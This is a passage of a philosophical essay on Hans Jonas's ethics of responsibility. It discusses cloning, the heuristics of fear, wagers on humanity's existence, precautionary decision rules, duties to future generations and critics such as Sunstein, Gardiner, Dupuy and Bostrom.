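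A Kantian can answer that Jonas has applied only half of Kant's test. Kant also rejected maxims that are consistent but that no rational being could will, such as never helping anyone, because anyone who adopts that maxim will need help himself. Similarly, we depend on earlier generations having left us a habitable earth, so we cannot will that every generation should use it up. This is a good argument against leaving our descendants a ruined planet, but it is less clear that the argument forbids a generation to have no descendants at all, and there Jonas's point holds. He said that the reason humanity ought to go on existing could only be metaphysical, and he left it for the 1979 book.

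Kant's test also has an advantage that Jonas passed over. One motorist's exhaust does not threaten the permanence of human life, so Jonas's new imperative, applied to him alone, permits it. But he fails Kant's test once he asks what would happen if everyone did the same. Jonas accepted that his rule was meant for public policy rather than private conduct. Yet he also said that a responsible person must will the cumulative effects along with the single act, and he did not explain how an individual should do this when his own contribution makes no difference.

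### Cloning as a test case

Jonas argued against human cloning in "Biological Engineering—A Preview" (1974), and The Personalist Project's *Cloning and the right to ignorance* quotes the essay's central passage at length. In 1997, after scientists announced the birth of the cloned sheep Dolly, Leon Kass recalled in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* that Jonas was one of the few who had opposed human cloning a quarter of a century earlier.

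A clone has the same genes as its donor, the person whose cell it comes from. Identical twins also share their genes, but they grow up together, so neither can look at the other to see how his own life will turn out. The clone's donor has already lived, and somebody chose him because of what he became. Kass gives the example of a couple who clone the pianist Arthur Rubinstein and therefore have the boy learn the piano. The clone and everyone who knows he is a clone will measure his life against the donor's.

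Jonas did not believe that genes determine a life, but he argued that cloning would still wrong the clone, because the people who made him acted on that belief and would go on doing so. He held that a person can find out who he is only if he does not know in advance, so everyone has a right to ignorance about his own future. Jonas called violating this right a crime that "must not be committed even once".

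Habermas later worried, similarly, that genetic enhancement points children towards particular choices in life. In *Ethical Implications of Human Cloning*, the philosopher Michael Sandel replies to arguments of this kind that nobody chooses his own genes. This does not answer Jonas's objection, which was that the clone knows too much, not that somebody else chose for him. A better reply to Jonas is that the supposed knowledge is false, so parents and teachers could correct it. Heirs to a throne or a family firm also grow up under heavy expectations, and nobody calls their birth a crime. Jonas could say that an heir, unlike a clone, has not watched his own face grow old in photographs. But this is a difference of degree, which makes an absolute prohibition hard to justify.

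Kant's universalizability test, as Jonas understood it, would permit cloning. We can imagine without contradiction a world in which everyone who wanted a child copied someone they admired, though it would be a duller one. Kant's rule against treating people merely as means is more useful here, since the couple want the boy for the sake of another man's career.

Jonas's imperative would also permit a single clone, because one copied pianist does not endanger the permanence of genuine human life. It would forbid cloning only if so many people began life with a script that few were left to find their own way. His absolute prohibition of cloning has to rest on the right to ignorance, which, like his limits on medical experiments, protects the individual.

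These two concerns may conflict. In 1969 Jonas argued that society may demand sacrifices of individuals only in an emergency that threatens its existence. By 1972 he believed that technology had put humanity's existence in question for as long as people possess it. If that counts as an emergency, society could demand such sacrifices at any time.

### Whether earlier ethics was so short-sighted

Jonas's claim about "all previous ethics" was sweeping. Plato described in the *Critias* how the hills of Attica had lost their trees and then their soil, so he, at least, knew that land can suffer permanent damage. The Talmud has a story about a man who plants a carob tree, which will not bear fruit for seventy years, because his ancestors planted trees for him. In 1874 the English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick argued that a person's happiness counts the same whenever he lives.

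Jonas himself had supplied a counterexample in a 1967 talk at a New York synagogue, which Fossa found among Jonas's papers. He said that the Jewish tradition makes man the "caretaker" of a world that God found good, and that this could help to restrain the exploitation of nature. He ended by advising his audience, "Don't be too sure, don't be too modern." Five years later he told the scholars in Los Angeles that "no previous ethics has prepared us" for the role of steward.

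The man with the carob tree is thinking of his descendants, but he takes it for granted that there will be some and that carob trees will grow for them. Jonas could still make the narrower claim that moralists had cared about posterity without having to ask whether there would be any. Sidgwick's principle does apply to that question, but its answer depends on how happy future people are likely to be. Jonas wanted an obligation that would hold even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness.

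He did not yet have an argument for such an obligation. "And here is where I get stuck," he told his audience. Modern science had given people these powers and had also destroyed their confidence that any norm could have a foundation. This was the nihilism he had described twenty years before. He wondered whether an ethics strong enough for such powers was possible without a sense of the sacred. But since nobody can believe at will, he thought philosophers would have to rely on reason.

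## The heuristics of fear in the 1979 book

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, Jonas postponed the search for a foundation, on which he had got stuck in 1972. In the second chapter, "On Principles and Method", he first considers how people can find out what they must protect, and then how they should act when nobody knows where their technology will lead. Fear plays a part in both answers, first as a way of discovering values and then as a guide to decisions.

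### Learning from what might be lost

Jonas used the word "heuristic" in its older sense of an art of discovery, not in the usual sense of a rule of thumb. According to *The Heuristics of Fear* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015), Jonas held that people learn what they stand to lose only by learning that it is in danger. A town's residents, for example, may not realize that they care about their river until a factory turns the water brown. Jonas thought that people perceive evil far more easily than good, because they notice evil without looking for it and it leaves less room for differences of taste. He argued that without killing, nobody would have arrived at the commandment that declares life sacred.

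This gave Jonas a way to approach the question of what makes a human life "genuine", which he had left open in 1972. People can picture ways of losing such a life and notice what repels them, without first defining it. His example was *Brave New World* (1932), Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that breeds people for their jobs and keeps them content with a drug. Readers who recoil from these cheerful citizens learn that they value something besides contentment, and can then try to say what it is. Because this is a thought experiment, the imagined world has to be possible but doesn't have to be an accurate forecast.

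To recoil from something as a distortion, however, a person must already have some idea of the undistorted thing. Jonas himself wrote in *The Phenomenon of Life* that diagnosing an emergency implies an idea of what would not be one, as the idea of sickness implies that of health. This is consistent with the heuristics of fear if people discover the standard through the danger, even though the danger logically depends on the standard. For example, a man may learn what his knees did for him only when they begin to hurt, but the pain is a sign of damage only because knees are supposed to bend.

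A more serious problem is that people also recoil from harmless things. In 1802 the caricaturist James Gillray drew cows sprouting from the arms and faces of patients vaccinated with cowpox. Many of his contemporaries sincerely felt this horror, but it taught them nothing useful. Jonas conceded that what people fear most is not necessarily what most deserves fear, and he called the heuristics of fear only "an extremely useful first word" in the search for the good. Franzini Tibaldeo therefore corrects Denis Müller's reading that fear is the foundation of Jonas's imperative. He argues that fear suggests what might be worth protecting, while the imperative rests on a theory of being and responsibility.

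People can value something without first fearing its loss. A child who hears a violin for the first time may love the sound without any thought of losing it. Jonas's claim that fear shows people what they value holds best for goods so constant that nobody notices them, such as breathable air or the existence of people in a hundred years, and these were the goods he was worried about.

### Two duties

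Jonas contrasted the fear he called for with the fear of violent death, on which the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes based political order. Everybody fears violent death by nature and does not need to cultivate that fear. But people have no memory of harms that have never happened before, and little feeling for victims who are not yet born. Jonas therefore made it a duty to picture the distant effects of technology, using the best knowledge available, and a second duty to let the picture move us.

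*Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* (Ferguson, 2025) explains why Jonas needed the second duty. Jonas held that ethics must show both why an obligation is valid and how it can move the will. If nobody responded to duty with feeling, even the most cogent proof of a duty would move no one to act. He called the fear he had in mind "a spiritual sort of fear", and in a 1985 lecture he described it as a kind of pity, felt in advance, for later generations.

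One objection to a duty to fear is that nobody can feel fear on command, and many philosophers hold that people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do. Ferguson compares Jonas's demand to the climate activist Greta Thunberg's statement at the World Economic Forum in 2019 that she wanted adults to panic. People who say that someone ought to be afraid may mean that the fear would fit the facts, that it would be useful, or that a good person would feel it. Ferguson thinks that Jonas meant all of these and something more, which he explains through Aristotle. For Aristotle, fear arises when we imagine a coming evil, and imagining is at least partly up to us. Fear also makes its object seem close. On this interpretation, the duty to fear is a duty to deliberately imagine in a certain way, which may lead a person to see that his feelings have been too narrow.

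Ferguson's version answers the objection, since people can decide to imagine things. It also weakens the demand, because a person could meet it by conscientiously studying the prospect of a flooded coast and still not have the feeling that Jonas expected to produce action. Picturing a larger catastrophe may even move him less, since the psychologist Paul Slovic has found that people's compassion often fades as the number of victims rises.

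Jonas most wanted people to picture the danger of pollution and the exhaustion of the earth. He thought these followed from the ordinary working of industrial societies, whereas governments could avoid nuclear war by not starting it. Environmental damage builds up too slowly to frighten anyone by itself.

### Why the bad forecast comes first

Imagining a catastrophe shows at most that it could happen, and anyone who wants to go ahead can produce another forecast in which everything turns out well. Jonas saw that this uncertainty might make his ethics useless in practice. He responded with a new rule, which he said he was putting crudely, that people should listen more to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of salvation.

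The rule applies only where an action could have apocalyptic results. In private life, Jonas thought, people do well to ignore remote hopes and fears, and a person who broods over the unknown will never get round to doing good. The rule concerns how much weight to give bad forecasts, not how likely they are to come true. Jonas had three reasons for it.

Jonas argues for giving bad forecasts more weight than good ones partly by comparing technology with evolution, which proceeds by small steps. Most mutations that make a difference are harmful, but each begins in a single organism and usually disappears with its descendants, so a species can survive countless mistakes. Engineers combine many such steps into a few large ones. American companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and within a few decades drivers were burning it on every inhabited continent, long before researchers established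 how badly it harmed children's brains. When people make only a few changes on this scale, they cannot rely on good results to make up for bad ones.

Natural changes have not always been so harmless. Well over two billion years ago, microbes began filling the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life then on Earth. But the change took many millions of years, and living things had time to adapt.

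Jonas also argued that people lose control of a development once it is under way. They are free to take the first step, but each step makes the next one necessary. A city that builds its suburbs around the car cannot easily give up cars, even if most residents want to. In 1980, a year after Jonas's book, the British scholar David Collingridge described the same problem. While a technology is new, people could change it easily but do not know what needs changing, and by the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. Waiting for proof therefore means acting too late. This is a good reason for caution about technologies that are hard to withdraw, but it hardly applies to a medicine that doctors can quickly stop prescribing.

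The third reason is the worth of what people might lose. Jonas argued that human nature, "the heritage of a past evolution", cannot be altogether bad, because it has given people the ability to tell good from bad. Those who want to redesign human beings must rely on that ability to decide what would be an improvement. If they distrust what evolution has made, they have no reason to trust their own designs. The argument is neat, but it protects less of human nature than Jonas wanted. It shows that people should not damage their capacity for judgement, and someone can accept that and still judge that humanity would be better off without Huntington's disease.

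Jonas added that this heritage contains something absolute, a highest good that people hold in trust. When it is in danger, they risk an infinite loss for a finite gain. He answered the charge of pessimism by saying that the real pessimists think so little of what exists that they would risk it for a possible improvement.

### What people may stake on an action

Jonas justified giving priority to the bad forecast by asking what a person may gamble with. Since nobody fully controls the consequences of their actions, every action contains an element of what he called a wager.

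Jonas rejected the simple rule that nobody may stake what belongs to someone else, because he thought it impossible to follow. Human lives are so entangled that almost anything a person does affects others, and staying passive is also a way of acting. He quoted Goethe's remark that whoever acts is always without conscience, and concluded that everyone who acts must accept some guilt. At this point he ruled out frivolity, such as risking something large for a trivial end. A person may perhaps be frivolous with his own life, but not when other people are involved.

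Jonas then asked whether a person may stake everything that others have, above all their lives. He held that no one may do so for their own advantage, even to save their own life. A harder case is the statesman who takes his country into a war it might not survive. Jonas thought this could be morally right, but only in an extreme emergency, to ward off a terrible future and not to bring about a splendid one, because people can live without the supreme good but not with the supreme evil. A government may therefore risk the nation to save it from enslavement, but not to found an empire.

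Jonas denied that this exception covers technology. In the German text, he writes that people undertake the great ventures of technology to keep improving on what they have achieved, and at their most ambitious to create a paradise on earth, rather than to save what exists or end what is unbearable. Someone who forgoes such improvements loses only what goes beyond necessity.

Jonas also set a limit that holds even in an emergency. A statesman who risks his nation knows that humanity and the living world will go on if he loses, so he may not save the nation by means that could destroy humanity. The statesman can also suppose that the people he represents would understand his decision. Jonas thought nobody can suppose this of future human beings when the decision concerns whether they will exist, or will exist only in a degraded form. He allowed that one can discuss an individual's right to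 commit suicide, but held that humanity has no such right.

From these steps he drew his principle that nobody may ever stake the "existence or essence of man as a whole", as quoted in Claremont Review of Books. Essence matters as much as existence because he wanted to exclude Huxley's world as well as human extinction. He argued that a patient may sometimes reasonably choose a radical cure that could kill him, but humanity should prefer even imperfect palliatives.

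Jonas described the principle as a reversal of Descartes, who treated whatever he could doubt as false in order to reach certain truth. Under Jonas's principle, people making decisions about humanity's existence should treat some doubtful possibilities as if they were certain. He also compared it with Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that a person who bets on God risks only the short pleasures of this life and may win eternal happiness. Jonas objected that if there is no eternity, the believer has sacrificed the only existence he will ever have, and since any existence is infinitely valuable compared with nothing, this bet too may bring an infinite loss. His own principle forbids betting everything and offers no reward to the person who follows it.

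### Expected value, maximin and Jonas's ban

Suppose a government can adopt a policy with a 95 per cent chance of a gain of 100 and a 5 per cent chance of human extinction, which its advisers score as 0. The alternative is a sure gain of 20. A common way to compare the two is by expected value, the sum of each outcome multiplied by its probability. The risky policy has an expected value of 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 = 95, compared with 20 for the sure gain, so an adviser who maximises expected value recommends the gamble.

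Another method is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is 0 for the gamble and 20 for the safe policy, so under maximin the government takes the sure gain. Jonas would make the same choice, but he would rule out the gamble before comparing any numbers, because it risks the existence of humanity for the sake of an improvement.

If the gamble risks a loss of 50 instead of extinction, its expected value falls only slightly, to 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 50 = 92.5. Under maximin the government still refuses, since −50 is worse than 20. But humanity would survive a loss of 50, so the ban no longer applies, and Jonas would permit the gamble provided that it was not frivolous and did not stake everything that somebody else has.

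Maximin can also permit a gamble that Jonas's ban forbids. If extinction is scored as 0 and the safe policy brings a sure loss of 10, the worst outcome of the original gamble scores higher than the safe policy. Maximin would then have the government risk human extinction to avoid a modest loss.

| Choice | Expected value | Maximin | Jonas's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of +100 and 5% chance of extinction (0), or a sure +20 | Gamble (95 against 20) | Sure gain (20 against 0) | Sure gain |
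| 95% chance of +100 and 5% chance of −50, or a sure +20 | Gamble (92.5 against 20) | Sure gain (20 against −50) | Either, within limits |
| 95% chance of +100 and 5% chance of extinction (0), or a sure −10 | Gamble (95 against −10) | Gamble (0 against −10) | Sure loss |

Scoring extinction at 0 favours the gamble, because it treats the end of humanity as no worse than gaining nothing. With that score, an adviser who maximises expected value would accept any chance of extinction below 80 per cent to win 100 instead of 20. He could answer that he had chosen the wrong score. If he scores extinction below −1,500, the expected value of the gamble in the first row drops below 20 and he agrees with Jonas. The dispute is then about how bad extinction is, and the adviser does not need a new kind of ethics to refuse the bet.

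Jonas's phrase about an infinite loss is better read as saying that no gain, however large, can make the risk of extinction permissible. If the adviser entered minus infinity for extinction, as the phrase suggests, the expected value would be minus infinity whether the chance of extinction was one in two or one in a trillion, and the adviser could no longer tell which of two dangerous policies was worse.

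The limits in the second row also cause problems. Jonas said that nobody may stake the whole of another person's interests, including his life, except to avert the greatest evil. A loss of 50 might be slightly higher taxes for everyone, or a thousand deaths. Read strictly, Jonas's rule forbids a government to build a motorway to shorten journeys, because some drivers are certain to die on it. Jonas left the question of how far people may knowingly endanger others to the applied part of ethics, so his wager argument is precise about risks to humanity as a whole but vague about risks to individuals.

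### Dangers on both sides

Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, reports general agreement that Jonas laid the theoretical foundation for the precautionary principle, although Jonas never mentions it by name. The principle is a legal and policy rule that governments may guard against serious or irreversible harm before anyone has proved it. Its best-known critic, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, a regulator who bans a new drug protects patients from its side effects but leaves others to die of the disease.

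Sunstein explained why the rule still seems to give guidance. People notice vivid risks and overlook the rest, so they apply precaution to the risk that frightens them. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads in the following year as a result. Germany decided to close its nuclear reactors after the accident at Fukushima in 2011. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly because coal-fired power stations ran more and caused more air pollution.

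Jonas had said himself that inaction is a form of action, so he could not reply that doing nothing is innocent. He would have to argue that the ban covers only total losses. A reactor accident and the soot from coal are both terrible, but neither ends humanity or changes what human beings are, so the ban leaves the choice between them to ordinary judgement. This avoids Sunstein's paralysis but gives regulators no help with most of their decisions.

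Franzini Tibaldeo emphasises that Jonas did not want fear to paralyse anyone. Jonas meant it as a counterweight to hope, and he wrote that hope and daring should lead in some periods, but not in his own. Ferguson notes that the book's closing lines refer to Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault one is more prone to. On this reading the one-sidedness is deliberate, and Jonas would have had to change the rule for a society that had become too timid. Sunstein's evidence suggests that a society can be reckless about some dangers and timid about others at once. In that case, people should picture the harm that may come from refusing a technology as vividly as the harm that may come from using it. Jonas did not say this, but it follows from his view of inaction.

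His claim that technology serves improvement and not rescue is harder to defend. By common estimates, between two-fifths and half of the world's people depend on synthetic nitrogen fertiliser for their food. When chemists developed the process for making it before the First World War, it might have seemed an improvement rather than a necessity. Giving it up now would starve billions. Jonas's own second reason for caution, that the first steps of a technology make the later ones unavoidable, implies this kind of dependence. If he was right, many technologies eventually become necessary to save what exists, and his exception for emergencies begins to apply to them.

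### How small a chance counts

In 1999 some people feared that a new particle accelerator on Long Island might create a form of matter that would convert the whole earth into itself. A committee of physicists answered that cosmic rays had struck the moon with comparable violence for billions of years without destroying it, but they could not show that the chance was exactly zero. If people must treat every possible route to extinction as a certainty, they would have had to abandon the accelerator, along with almost anything else that someone could tell a frightening enough story about. A similar story could also support running the accelerator, since the experiment might have led to a discovery that later saves humanity.

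Jonas wrote only of possibilities "of a certain kind", without giving a threshold. A number would not easily fix this, because a limit that looks strict for each decision can still allow a reckless total risk, and Jonas was worried about effects that add up. Suppose governments permit any technology whose chance of ending humanity is at most 1 per cent. If they permit a hundred technologies, each with an independent 1 per cent chance, the chance that humanity survives them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

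The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a better remedy in "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006). He started from three conditions that John Rawls had set for using maximin. The people deciding must either lack reliable probabilities or have good reason to discount the ones they have. They must care little about what they could gain above the safe minimum. The options they reject must have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner added that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which excludes fantasies. Under these conditions, he argued, precaution is reasonable and avoids maximin's notorious absurd results. The economist John Harsanyi had pointed out in 1975, for example, that a person who always followed maximin could never cross a street.

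Two of these conditions resemble Jonas's claims that people can do without further improvements in technology and could not accept the loss. Gardiner's test also explains why maximin goes wrong in the second row of the table, where a loss of 50 may be bearable and a gain of 100 may matter a great deal. But Gardiner defends less than Jonas claimed. In the first row the government knows the probabilities, so Rawls's first condition fails and Gardiner's argument no longer supports a refusal, whereas Jonas would still refuse. Sunstein himself partly agreed in *Laws of Fear*, where he accepted a principle against catastrophe for cases in which regulators cannot assign probabilities to the worst outcomes, though he wanted them to consider the costs.

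The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy thought that this discussion mistakes the obstacle. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* ("For an Enlightened Doomsaying", 2002), which owes much to Jonas, he argued that people usually know enough about coming catastrophes but do not believe what they know, so better estimates will not help. He also argued that a catastrophe seems impossible until it happens, so if people prevent it, it goes on seeming impossible and their efforts look wasted. After programmers had spent years repairing software to prevent the year 2000 computer bug, many people concluded that the warnings had been a hoax.

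Jonas had seen part of this problem. According to a summary of his symposium paper *The Heuristics of Fear*, he hoped to be a Cassandra in reverse. In Greek legend nobody believed Cassandra's true prophecies of disaster, but Jonas wanted people to believe his warnings and so prove them wrong. Dupuy's solution was to think of the catastrophe as already fixed in the future, while leaving a small uncertainty about whether it will happen. He compared this with nuclear deterrence, which he thought works because each side sees the disaster as a shared fate rather than a policy option.

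This account of why warnings fail is shrewd, but it is a poor guide for choosing between policies. A government that treats every foreseen catastrophe as its fate still has to decide which ones to spend money on preventing, so it needs some idea of how likely each one is. The recommendation also undermines itself, because a person who really believes that the future is fixed has little reason to try to change it.

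### When every course risks everything

Jonas's ban on risking humanity's survival presupposes that at least one option avoids that risk. Suppose astronomers find that an asteroid has a 10 per cent chance of hitting the earth and wiping out humanity, and engineers can deflect it by a method that has a 1 per cent chance of causing the same disaster. Read literally, the ban forbids both trying to deflect the asteroid and leaving it alone, though nearly everyone would try to deflect it.

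Jonas's exception for the statesman points towards the same answer, since the engineers would be averting the supreme evil and not pursuing a supreme good. But he restricted that exception to cases in which humanity would survive a failure, and here it would not. His preference for palliatives suggests looking for a milder measure that leaves later choices open, which is sensible if such a measure exists. If every measure carries some risk of extinction, the only reasonable course is to compare the probabilities, although Jonas gave priority to the bad forecast because such probabilities are so uncertain.

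Franzini Tibaldeo notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has criticised Jonas as a conservative. In 2002 Bostrom proposed that people in this situation should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He also showed that maximin gives absurd advice here. Humanity might die out whatever anyone does, so the worst outcome of every option is extinction, and a person who follows maximin should choose whatever is most enjoyable on the assumption that the end is near.

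Bostrom's rule keeps Jonas's refusal to trade human survival for ordinary benefits, and under it the engineers should launch. It is probably the best repair of the ban, though Jonas would have had to give up the idea that the principle itself contains no uncertainty. He might also have disputed which outcomes count as acceptable. Suppose a government could halve the risk of extinction by keeping the whole population permanently sedated. It would stake humanity's essence if it did so and humanity's existence if it did not, and the ban on staking either gives no basis for choosing which to risk.

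## The duty to future generations in the 1979 book

Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity's existence assumes that humanity ought to go on existing. In 1972 he admitted that he had no argument for this. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* he tried to supply one, after first explaining why the usual way of arguing for a duty would not work.

### Why rights are not enough

Most duties correspond to a right. A borrower must repay a loan because the lender has a right to the money, and each relies on the other to keep the agreement. Jonas thought this arrangement leaves out the unborn. Someone who does not exist cannot claim anything, so nobody has a right to be born, and people living in 2300 can do nothing for us in return. As *Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) explains, he wanted a principle "independent of any idea of a right and therefore also of a reciprocity".

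A defender of rights can answer, as the American philosopher Joel Feinberg argued, that people who do not exist yet will have rights once they do. On this view, someone who buries a bomb timed to explode in a hundred years violates the rights of the people it kills, even though none of them was alive when he buried it. Jonas partly accepted this reasoning for people who are going to exist anyway. But it cannot show that there ought to be any future people, and Feinberg himself knew of no reason to say that they have a right to come into existence.

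Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, finds the same gap in John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. Rawls imagined contemporaries choosing principles for their society without knowing their place in it or which generation they belong to. Saving for their successors would leave them with less and could not make their predecessors save for them, so Rawls had to assume that they care about their immediate descendants. His theory then sets out what a generation owes its successors if it has any. On such a theory, a generation that leaves a depleted earth wrongs its successors, but one that leaves an uninhabitable earth wrongs nobody, because it has no successors.

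### Existence before condition

Jonas separated the duty to ensure that human beings continue to exist from the duty concerning the condition in which they live, and put existence first. If only their condition mattered, a generation that expected its descendants to be miserable could fulfill its duty by having no children.

Jonas also distrusted judging our conduct by what our descendants would complain about. People whose rulers had conditioned them to be content, like the citizens of Huxley's *Brave New World*, would accuse nobody, and Jonas thought their silence would be a reason to blame us. He concluded that we should protect our descendants' capacity for duty more than their right to happiness, because he considered happiness too vague a standard. His first imperative, that there be a mankind, also forbids us to leave behind any condition that "contradicts the reason why the existence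 of mankind is mandatory at all".

If humanity must continue, some people must have children. The philosopher Tim Mulgan would reject any theory that denies that having children is morally optional, an intuition he considers decisive. Jonas distinguished the unconditional duty of mankind to exist from the conditional duty of each individual, and the two do not conflict while enough people want children. If births fell so far that humanity was dying out, some people would have a duty to have children, and Jonas gave no rule for deciding who. A government could at least begin by making it easier to raise children, without forcing anyone to have them.

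### The argument step by step

Jonas developed his grounds for the first imperative over several chapters, and not in a straight line. They come down to six steps.

1. Nature contains purposes, because every living thing acts to keep itself alive.
2. The capacity to have purposes is good in itself, whatever the particular purposes are.
3. Whatever is good in itself ought to exist.
4. This becomes a duty for somebody when the good thing can perish and its survival depends on a being that can recognise its claim.
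5. Human beings are the only such beings we know of, and technology has made humanity's own survival depend on what they do.
6. They must therefore see to it that responsibility does not vanish from the world, which means that there must always be human beings capable of it.

In his philosophy of life, Jonas had argued that organisms have purposes. In the 1979 book he approached purpose through four examples: a hammer, a court of law, walking and the digestive organs. A hammer has no purpose of its own. A court is also a human invention, but it works only if its judges want to do justice, so the purpose is active inside it. Digestion is useful to the animal although no animal decides to digest. Jonas wanted these cases to lead the reader from conscious aims to aims that need no consciousness. As in his letters of 1944, he then extended purpose to matter itself. Sève (1990), in *Hans Jonas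 et l'éthique de la responsabilité*, points out that Jonas claimed only that this view was reasonable and probable. The duty to humanity does not depend on it, because the next step of the argument needs only the purposes of living things.

Jonas's argument depends mostly on the claim that the capacity for purposes is good, which he supported by comparing existence with nothingness. He reasoned that only something that exists can be good or bad, so a world in which value is possible has an advantage over nothingness, even if it contains evil. But such a world also makes disvalue possible. The philosopher David Benatar argued in *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) that the absence of suffering is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, whereas the absence of pleasure is bad only if someone is deprived of it. If he is right, nothingness is better than a world that contains suffering. Benatar's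 premise is disputable, as is Jonas's premise that mere openness to good and bad is itself good.

Jonas also argued that nobody can consistently reject purposes. A person who seeks nirvana, in the sense of release from all striving, has made that release his purpose. The seeker's position is paradoxical, but this does not show that having purposes is good. Someone lying awake at night wants to stop wanting anything for a few hours, and he does not contradict himself by falling asleep.

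The third step is Jonas's definition of the good as something "whose being possible entails the demand for its being or becoming actual". Sève traces this to the seventeenth-century philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who held that every possible thing strives to exist in proportion to the richness of its nature. Leibniz was describing how the world came about, and Jonas turned the description into a moral demand. Taken literally, the demand would require as many creatures as possible, since each would have purposes. Jonas did not accept this, because he also held that what does not yet exist has no right to exist. To resolve this, Sève suggests that we have to preserve the possibility of such beings in general but need not bring about each possible individual.

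Jonas distinguished what ought to be from what somebody ought to do. It may be good that there are whales, but nobody had a duty to protect them until people could wipe them out. Whalers therefore have a duty to spare the great whales, but nobody has a duty to rescue every species that is losing out to its natural competitors. In a 1992 book, Jonas gave two conditions for such a duty: the being is vulnerable, and it is exposed to someone's power.

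This gives every living thing some claim on the person who can destroy it, including the bacteria that a doctor kills with antibiotics. Tiarsmith worries that the argument proves too much. Jonas hinted that richer purposes outrank simpler ones, and he regarded human freedom, which includes choosing one's own aims, as the highest form of purpose. Such a ranking lets the doctor use the antibiotics, but it needs its own defence, since Jonas held that human beings have no advantage over other creatures as ends in themselves, except that they alone can take responsibility for the rest.

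The 1992 book relies more directly on this exception. In what he called a metaphysical deduction, Jonas argued that anyone capable of responsibility is responsible, among other things, for there being responsible beings in the future. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* considers this the clearest version, and it explains why humanity comes before other species. But a duty does not usually include a duty to make sure that someone will always have it. Firefighters must put out fires, but if fires became impossible, they would wrong nobody by disbanding. Similarly, if human beings died out, whales would lose their protectors but also the main threat to them. Jonas has to add that a world with responsible beings is better than one without them, which brings back the claim about value that the deduction seemed to avoid.

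Jonas described man as the only being "known to us" who can have responsibility, so his argument does not strictly exclude a successor of another kind, even an artificial one.

### The newborn, the parent and the statesman

Jonas wanted to support his abstract reasoning with a concrete case. He thought one clear counterexample would refute Hume's rule that no "ought" follows from an "is", and he chose a newborn child, whose "mere breathing uncontradictably addresses an ought to the world around". He held that adults would be obliged to help even if nature had not given them strong instincts to do so. He admitted that people can ignore this obligation, so he called it irrefutable but not irresistible.

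*Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that some people may feel nothing when they see a newborn, and that one such person is enough to show that the example is not universally valid. This is too quick, since a colour-blind person does not disprove the existence of red. But there are independent tests for colour blindness, and Jonas gives no comparable test for blindness to obligation. History adds to the difficulty, since Greek and Roman parents sometimes left unwanted infants outdoors to die. Aristotle, whom Jonas admired, recommended a law against rearing deformed infants, though he knew they were breathing.

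A follower of Hume can agree that everyone should feed the child and still deny that this follows from the facts alone. On this view, we add the premise that people should help the helpless, and we hardly notice because nobody disputes it. The example does show that some obligations are more certain than any theory about them, but those obligations may still depend on a moral premise.

The newborn also differs from the future people Jonas wanted to protect because it already exists. Jonas acknowledged this, and Sève remarks that he came close to contradicting himself by treating the child as both the archetype of responsibility and an exception to it. The child needs someone to feed, wash and comfort it, while people in the distant future need the living to refrain from certain things, which nobody can specify in much detail. The newborn's case also cannot explain why anyone should conceive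 a child.

Jonas used "responsibility" to mean a duty to do something in the future, which a person has because another's welfare is in his hands. Parents have this responsibility for their children. The older sense of the word concerns what someone has already done, as when a factory owner has to pay for the fish that his waste has killed. A gambler who stakes his own savings is reckless, but if he has children to support he is also irresponsible, even if he wins. According to Chernilo (2017), in *Responsibility*, Jonas thought parental care was the only fully selfless behaviour that nature supplies, so parents are inclined to do what duty requires of them.

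Unlike a parent, a statesman chooses his responsibility and often fights to get it, but Jonas thought the two were similar. Both look after the whole of other people's lives, from food to education, and neither can stop for long because the needs continue. Both also prepare for a time when they will no longer be in charge. A parent's task ends when the child is independent, and Jonas thought that a statesman has to leave conditions in which later statesmen can still act. That duty is the closest model for what he asked of humanity as a whole.

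The comparison with parents and children fits future people better than present ones. Citizens are adults who can answer back, and a ruler who treats them as children takes away some of the independence that good parents try to foster. The unborn cannot vote or protest, so their relation to the living is unavoidably unequal, like an infant's to a parent.

### Genuine human life and the image of man

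In the preface to the German edition, Jonas wrote that he was concerned with "the image of man" as well as with survival. By this he meant an idea of what it is to be human that people live up to or betray. *Technology as a Threat to the Image of Human Being* (de Oliveira, 2025) explains that for Jonas, no perfected human being is still to come. Genuine man has existed throughout history, in his greatness and his wretchedness, and his freedom includes the possibility of doing wrong. Removing that possibility would remove the freedom as well.

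Genuine human life therefore includes freedom, the ability to hear a claim and take responsibility for it, and the risk of failing to do so. Jonas also included life among other species, because he believed that an impoverished nature makes human life poorer. He did not include any one culture or set of virtues. The task, he wrote, was to keep open the possibilities that come with the existence of the species, not to perpetuate "a particular image of man."

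Jonas's grounding of this duty clearly rules out rulers redesigning people to be docile, since such people could no longer be responsible for anything. It is much less clear about other changes to human beings. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that human moral psychology evolved in small groups and cannot cope with nuclear weapons or climate change, so scientists should look for biomedical ways to improve it. They start from the same danger as Jonas. He would have rejected a drug that made selfish choices impossible. But a drug that only made people care somewhat more about distant generations would strengthen the capacity he wanted to preserve, and his six steps contain no reason against it.

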